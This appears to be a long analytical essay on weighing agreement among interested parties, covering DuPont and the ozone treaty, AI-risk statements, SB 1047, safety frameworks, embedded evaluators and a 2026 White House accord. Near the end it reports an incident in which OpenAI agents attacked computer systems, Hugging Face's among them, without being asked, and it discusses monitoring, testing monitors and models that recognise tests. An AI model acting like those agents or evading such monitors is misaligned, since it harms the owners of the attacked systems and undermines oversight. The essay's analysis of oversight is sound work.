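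The hole is a noisier measure because it also depends on the weather. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reported that the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. A year later the hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of records. An unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica had enlarged the region cold enough for ozone destruction. In an announcement by NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, veteran ozone scientist Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their peak. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was also shallower than other large holes.

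An international assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported more recent research suggesting a delay of up to ten years, partly because of emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials.

The evidence strongly suggests that the treaty worked, but mainly in its strengthened form. When DuPont backed limits in 1986, it meant a cap on growth. In 1988 its scientists concluded that restoring the stratosphere would require almost eliminating CFC production. An outsider who had accepted DuPont's advice in 1986 would have been right to support limits but would have underestimated how strict they had to be.

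Some substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them too, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). DuPont also backed restrictions on HFCs.

### When a biased adviser agrees

An adviser with a known bias can be more useful than a neutral one. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modeled a rational decision maker who receives imperfect advice, and showed that it can make sense to seek out advisers with a particular leaning, even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice.

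Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed limit on a chemical has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and will vote for it only if that chance rises above 50 percent. The table uses invented figures for four advisers who might endorse the limit.

| Adviser | Endorses a sound limit | Endorses an unsound limit | Likelihood ratio | Probability after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral scientist | 75% | 25% | 3 | 43% |
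| Manufacturer that would lose money | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| Manufacturer that would make money | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Manufacturer equally likely to lose or make money | 55% | 32.5% | 1.7 | 30% |

The neutral scientist's endorsement raises the probability that the limit is sound only to 43 percent, so the legislator votes no whatever the scientist says. An endorsement from a manufacturer that would lose money raises it to 60 percent and changes the vote. If half of all proposals were sound, the manufacturer would be right 62.5 percent of the time and the scientist 75 percent. But the manufacturer so rarely supports a bad limit that its support is stronger evidence. Its opposition would lower the probability only to about 16 percent, because it opposes most limits anyway.

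A legislator who already doubts the limit therefore has good reason to consult an adviser who shares those doubts, even though this might look like refusing to hear the other side. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy. An unexpected objection from an adviser known to favor a policy can show a leader its dangers more clearly than a neutral adviser's objection could.

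To weigh the endorsement correctly, the legislator has to know the direction of the manufacturer's bias. If the manufacturer has a profitable substitute, its endorsement leaves the legislator at 25 percent instead of 60. If the legislator beforehand thinks the manufacturer is equally likely to lose or make money from the limit, the figure is 30 percent. A company that stands to profit is much more likely to give an endorsement, so after hearing it, this legislator should be about 86 percent sure that the company would profit from the limit. People who treated DuPont's 1986 announcement as a costly concession gave it too much weight if they knew about the company's losses from the aerosol ban but not about its substitutes.

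Interested parties often know things that neutral ones do not. DuPont could judge better than most scientists how long it would take to build factories for substitutes, and the case for a phase-out became much stronger once industry conceded that five years was enough. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader's choice between a friendly adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. The leader sometimes stops consulting the friendly adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but replaces the informed adviser if that adviser's bias becomes large enough.

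### Advisers who want opposite things

Advisers may also tailor what they say to get the policy they want. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two such advisers in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, letting them rebut each other can lead them to reveal everything they know.

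If two CFC producers both want a weak limit and one exaggerates the cost of substitutes, the other has no reason to correct it. An environmental group that wants a strict limit does have a reason, and the producers can challenge any exaggeration by the group.

DuPont and the environmental groups had this kind of argument over hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs and told Congress it was too soon to give them up. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. In 1990 Congress adopted limits that included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. By 1991 DuPont accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs but still defended HCFC-123, which had less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting potential of a common CFC.

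The model assumes that the experts already know the truth, so a debate of this kind could not have revealed in 1986 what caused the Antarctic hole. Advisers' biases can also differ from one question to another. DuPont and the environmental groups had opposite biases about how fast to replace CFCs, but by 1986 both had reasons to want some limit on them. Their agreement on a limit was therefore weaker evidence than their long history of conflict suggested.

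### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some feared he would succeed. In American towns that closed bars on Sundays, Baptists supported the law on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it shut down their legal competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) argues that interest groups gain most from regulation when there is a serious public concern to address, as when the Baptists' moral case helps pass a law that the bootleggers profit from.

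Regulatory capture, which some critics accuse AI companies of seeking, occurs when firms shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the general theory in 1971. Firms can gain a great deal from rules that raise prices or keep out competitors, and a few large firms can organize easily. Each customer loses too little to make fighting the rules worthwhile.

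The CFC industry fits much of this description. Fewer than six large producers dominated it, and a refrigerator buyer would hardly notice the extra cost of a substitute. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most from the treaty. Developing countries wanted access to the new technology, but the treaty did not require the large companies to license it.

But DuPont did not control the outcome. Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers could earn as CFCs became scarce, and the United States moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Many electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy" and regard it as a model for other environmental problems.

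An alliance like this is easier to judge if we know whether the firm profits when the rule works or when it fails. The bootlegger profits from Sunday closing because people go on drinking. If the law stopped Sunday drinking, he would lose his customers, so his support is a sign that it won't. DuPont expected to profit when customers gave up CFCs and bought something else, and a treaty that everyone ignored would have earned it nothing. This motive was a good reason to be skeptical of DuPont's advice on timetables and substitutes, and it made the company's endorsement of limits weaker evidence. But in the example above, even an endorsement from the manufacturer that would make money raises the probability from 20 to 25 percent. DuPont's support would count against a limit only if the company favored unsound ones, and wanting to sell a substitute does not by itself make that likely.

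## Statements that advanced AI is dangerous, 2023 to 2025

Most people who warned about advanced AI between 2023 and 2025 only had to sign a statement, whereas DuPont backed limits that would change its business. Three public statements each drew support from a different mix of scientists, executives, campaigners and politicians. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have turned part of the warning into legal duties, and people who had signed the same statement took opposite sides on the bill.

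| Text | What it asked for | Response of leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Few of their employees signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it has scientific and public support | No head of an American frontier company signed |
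| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, tests, audits and penalties for the largest models | OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously favored the final version |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023. The institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to force the laboratories to stop if they did not do so quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

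The letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilization, so people with different worries could each find their own concern in it. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Few signers came from the leading AI companies, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked 143 early signers why they had signed the letter, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention.

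The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. James Koppel thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, while Alessandro Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. The sample is too small and self-selected to estimate how many of the 31,000 signers had similar reservations. But the interviews show that people may sign even a long and specific text without believing most of it.

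Some critics rejected the letter's entire account of the danger. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled their reply "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". The institute had cited a 2021 paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter within days. They argued that the harms come from what people and companies already do with AI, such as exploiting workers, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from this. The institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people can work on present and future harms together. These critics also wanted regulation, so they disagreed with the letter more about what the danger was than about whether governments should act.

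### Twenty-two words

Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed.

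The three chief executives had not signed the pause letter. Little about the technology could have changed their minds in two months, so the difference in wording most likely explains why they signed the new sentence. They could endorse it without stopping any work. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. The sentence did not specify what to do, unlike the agreements Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized.

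The statement also left room for disagreement about the danger itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and was surprised by the headlines that followed. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was about as serious a risk as pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought deserved serious attention but not panic. The wording allows this reading because many people expect humanity to survive a pandemic or even a nuclear war.

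An example with invented figures shows why vague wording attracts signers. Suppose a sentence has four plausible readings, and 30 percent of experts accept each one, independently of the others. If experts sign whenever they accept at least one reading, the share who sign is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

But only 0.3 ÷ 0.76, or about 39 percent, of these signers accept any particular reading. Suppose instead that a longer text makes four claims, that 70 percent of experts accept each one, and that experts sign only if they accept all four. Then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, of experts sign, and every signer accepts the same four claims. Real signers are less strict, as Vardi's example shows, so a detailed text narrows the range of opinions among signers but doesn't eliminate it.

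The number of signatures is a poor measure of this effect. The Center for AI Safety published hundreds of names and confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, while the Future of Life Institute invited the public to sign. A better measure is whether the same people, such as the three chief executives, sign one text and refuse another.

The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people took severe risks from AI seriously. They are weaker evidence of how likely those people thought extinction was, and almost no evidence of which remedy would work. A survey is better for judging the risk because it also includes people who disagree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance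 of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The question assumed that AI would come to outperform humans at every task.

The executives' signatures may not have been agreement against interest, even though companies don't usually warn that their products could kill everyone. The warning committed the companies to nothing, and such warnings can make a product sound powerful, so executives could sign whether they believed it or merely saw no harm in it. Sullivan reported in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that critics questioned whether such signers were acting in good faith.

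### A prohibition that signers read differently

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new, more definite statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

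Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that they were joined by Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry. The institute's website later showed more than 134,000 signatures. The statement had gained supporters across American politics but lost the companies' support. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), the institute's president wrote that he had personally invited the head of every American frontier company to sign, and none did. The companies' circumstances had also changed since 2023, so the wording may not be the only reason they didn't sign.

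Several people who took the danger seriously also refused to sign the statement. One signer of the 2023 sentence replied to Tegmark that he would gladly have signed a demand for scientific consensus alone. He objected to requiring public approval because smallpox vaccination and seatbelt laws had once been unpopular. An OpenAI employee thought the statement was too vague to become good law and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that an effective ban would require a dangerously powerful global authority.

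Supporters did not agree on what the prohibition would involve. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz also signed, and wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he understood the statement not to ask anyone to pause now or to stop building ordinary AI. But Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a version of the prohibition in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded that limit, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations used in training. Someone could therefore sign the statement sincerely and still strongly oppose that plan.

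Tegmark replied that experts and legislators can settle the details once the political will exists. He argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". This is a good defense of the statement as a way to build support. But the details may divide supporters more than they did with child labor, because everyone could recognize a child working in a factory, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows how much computing it would take to make one. A year earlier, details had already divided supporters of a much less ambitious measure in California.

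### SB 1047

The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to

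- write and follow a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut down the models it controlled;
- test whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation.

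If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, according to the advocacy site California Compute. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), although Altman had signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton and Bengio. Some OpenAI employees signed a petition in favor of the bill. Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk, who had signed the pause letter and now ran his own AI company,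 also supported the bill.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought it asked for little beyond what companies should already be doing. Developers would write their own safety plans, and outsiders could read them and check whether the developers followed them. Mowshowitz hoped in *Guide to SB 1047* that this scrutiny would push companies to do better, with court orders available if public pressure failed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it addressed, and that large AI models could make those harms easier to cause.

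When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, he agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to regulating models by size and cost because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it imposed strict duties on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on better evidence of what AI systems can do, but he did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

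His point about small models was partly right. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. A cheap model that could help someone make a weapon would have stayed outside the law unless developers had built it from a covered model. However, this gap is more a reason to add rules for small models than to leave large ones unregulated.

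A stronger objection is the lack of evidence about which safeguards work. The bill required "reasonable care", but without that evidence companies can't be sure what this means until a court decides, and they might spend heavily on precautions that make nobody safer. A supporter could answer that mandatory tests and incident reports are a good way to get the evidence. That is a better argument for the bill's reporting duties than for its penalties, and someone who fears extinction could reasonably accept the duties and reject the penalties.

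California did roughly this the following year with SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. The bill required large developers to publish safety plans but did not set standards for what the plans must contain.

Bengio and Newsom agreed that catastrophic risk called for action but disagreed about SB 1047, so the division over the bill doesn't show that anyone signed the 2023 sentence dishonestly. OpenAI had a financial reason to oppose the bill, so its opposition was weak evidence that the bill was bad. Amodei's qualified approval was better evidence in the bill's favor, because his company would have had to obey it.

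### How independent the signers were

The tens of thousands of signers did not reach their shared conclusion independently. Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organizations, and the other signers first saw it when someone asked them to sign. Its footnotes cited books by Russell and Tegmark and a paper by Hendrycks, who organized the next statement. Many of the signers who were interviewed also relied on the same argument, that developers do not understand how their models work. If that argument is wrong or exaggerated, many signers share the mistake.

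Signatories could also see who had signed before them. The Future of Life Institute invited its newsletter readers to sign the letter alongside Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that he expected the letter to have an impact because of its main signatories. For someone like him, famous names were a reason to sign even if they didn't change his view of the risk.

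The campaigns also had organizational ties. The institute ran both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and it published a guide to SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's sister organization, was among the groups behind *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Bengio and Russell supported all three statements. Treating the campaigns as independent discoveries of the danger therefore counts some of the same people several times.

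Some signatures are stronger evidence than others. Researchers who build AI systems can check the arguments for themselves, and might have refused to sign if they had found them weak. Mowshowitz's support was clearly not automatic, since he declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, before signing the two later statements.

Refusals may not have been independent either. Tegmark wrote that an employee of a leading company wanted to sign the 2025 statement but feared for his career. An OpenAI employee who replied to him doubted that signing would harm careers there, and knew of no colleague who had faced trouble for supporting SB 1047. Tegmark offered to let nervous employees promise to sign once a chosen number of their colleagues had done so. Their signatures would depend on one another by design, but they could reveal opinions that the employees would otherwise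 have hidden out of fear.

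## Testing models before release, from company frameworks to the 2026 accord

Most of the large developers that SB 53 covers had already written the kind of safety plan it requires, called a safety framework. A framework links levels of a model's capability to the safeguards its developer must have in place. Since 2023 the idea has spread from one nonprofit to the leading AI companies, an international pledge and several state laws. Those who adopted it agree on the approach, at least in outline. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the approach is sound if more of them reached that conclusion independently.

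### Threshold, test and safeguard

A framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving a person with basic training in biology enough help to make a weapon. The developer then needs a test for that ability. It could have biologists ask the model about the hardest steps, or compare how far novices get with and without the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards ready before release, or in some frameworks before further training. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against model theft.

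The threshold, the test and the safeguard all have to work. If each is adequate 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three are adequate at once only about 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

The test may be the hardest part to get right. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but one that fails may only have needed a better prompt or more time. A model can also be too capable for the available tests to measure. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment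 partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

### How the idea spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea and explained it publicly in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". It designed the proposal to appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry. Someone who expects no dangerous models for decades gives up little by promising safeguards for when they arrive.

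Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its own, so the two frameworks were not independent. But Anthropic had to work out what the idea would require of a company that sells models, and could have dropped the plan if it had seemed unworkable.

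OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion, which OpenAI later removed. In May 2024 Google DeepMind set its thresholds by asking how a model might cause severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need to do so. These choices are good evidence that both companies had thought about which dangers to track, but weaker evidence that either had compared thresholds and tests with other ways of managing the risk.

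Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies from several continents signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Several missed the deadline. Because all 16 signed the same text at the same summit, their signatures were closer to one event than to 16 separate judgments.

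California came closest to starting from scratch. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the problem, and in 2025 they drew on the history of other industries, including tobacco and energy, to recommend more transparency. SB 53 made that advice law and also required developers to follow the plans they published. The state had judged for itself that the public should see the plans, but it had not judged for itself which thresholds and safeguards they should contain.

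New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California finished SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

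Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 plan, that Anthropic helped to pass both laws and a similar one in Illinois. He explains that the company preferred transparency at that stage because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That is a reasonable argument, but the first company to adopt a framework also lobbied for the laws that might look like independent confirmation of the idea.

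Meanwhile Anthropic had changed its own policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the third version dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give adequate assurance about risk. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Two developers can therefore both have a "safety framework" even if only one has promised to stop.

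### What experts supported in 2023

In the spring of 2023, before Anthropic published its policy, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Support was almost unanimous for several of them, with 98 percent somewhat or strongly agreeing that the companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

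Nonresponse doesn't seriously threaten this result. If 50 of the 51 respondents supported outside audits and all 41 people who didn't reply opposed them, 54 percent of those invited would still have been in favor. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger concern, because Schuett and colleagues picked people they considered leading experts, and experts in such a small field tend to read the same papers.

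The respondents also agreed, on average, with all 50 statements. People who approve of nearly every precaution give an outsider little help in choosing among precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would endorse an effective measure 98 percent of the time and an ineffective one 90 percent of the time. The endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of only

0.98 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.09

Respondents at AI companies agreed more strongly on average than the others did. Although audits would inconvenience their employers, this may not have been agreement against interest. The list included practices that some of those employers already followed, and respondents didn't have to say who would conduct an audit or what should happen if a model failed it.

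### The plans of mid-2026

Three years later, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei partly answered those questions. The table compares their plans, based on Amodei's essay, Constantin's comparison of the three and Axios's reporting on Hassabis.

| Plan | Independent testing | Standards body | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Mandatory for models above a computing threshold | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects | The government could block or reverse a release |
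| Hassabis | Voluntary at first | Funded by industry, with federal oversight | Passing would later become a condition of entering the American market |
| Altman | By outsiders, before release | A single body led by the United States | The body could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous |

Amodei's plan is the most specific. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for these dangers, and the law would need protections against political favoritism.

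His account also helps explain why the companies converged. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that other companies had been coming around to positions Anthropic had held for years. If so, the companies were responding to the same evidence, and some were accepting an argument they had already heard. That evidence supports their shared view that the risks are real, but it has much less bearing on whether outside testers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

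More proposals followed in September. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI had backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. Elon Musk suggested that American companies and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults in each other's models, but they may also want to exaggerate those faults and learn each other's secrets.

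Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. She also wanted measurement standards, ways to pass bad results to outsiders who need them, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Her objection applies most to Hassabis's voluntary stage.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone.

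Apollo's example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident happened well before there was a final version to test, so a final test could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest here, since it is working toward becoming an embedded evaluator itself. But its argument depends on when the incident happened, which an outsider can check without relying on Apollo's judgment.

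An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer accept a team of them. The evaluators would report incidents, examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments, including any promise to limit its pace. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

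Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators with relevant expertise who hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

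Anthropic soon used its right to redact. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but outsiders had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

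Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that if evaluators publish only a general verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. She also thought it was premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thought evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

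Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that its authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and that it is not really independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

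Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could end it. The doubt about METR's judgment is harder to sustain, because METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. It found that Anthropic had concluded too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

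That record makes METR's agreement more informative, because METR has shown that it will object to weak evidence. But friends and colleagues who share assumptions about which dangers matter may argue fiercely about a survey and still overlook the same problem.

### The accord of September 29

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence", on September 29, 2026. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

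1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
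4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds a serious fault, final oversight rests with the company's own board, and the accord gives no government agency the power to stop a release. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

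The signatories could therefore agree while wanting very different things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Someone who wants a federal agency with a veto can see the accord as a first step, while someone who opposes such an agency can see it as a reason not to create one.

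The executives also faced strong shared pressures to sign. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and they signed it alongside a president whose government can restrict their products. Refusing would have been awkward, and signing created no legal duty. Anthropic's decision to accept embedded evaluators is better evidence of what the company believes, because it made that commitment before the accord and the commitment goes further than the third layer requires.

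The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An auditor might confirm that a company ran its monitoring software every day as promised. An evaluator might hide dangerous behavior in a set of records to see whether the software finds it, and a company that passed the auditor's check could still fail this one.

### Two explanations for low risk

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best test so far of whether a developer and an outside evaluator agree for the same reasons. In one part of the report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was also that this risk was low.

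Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining kinds of misalignment. The report also lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

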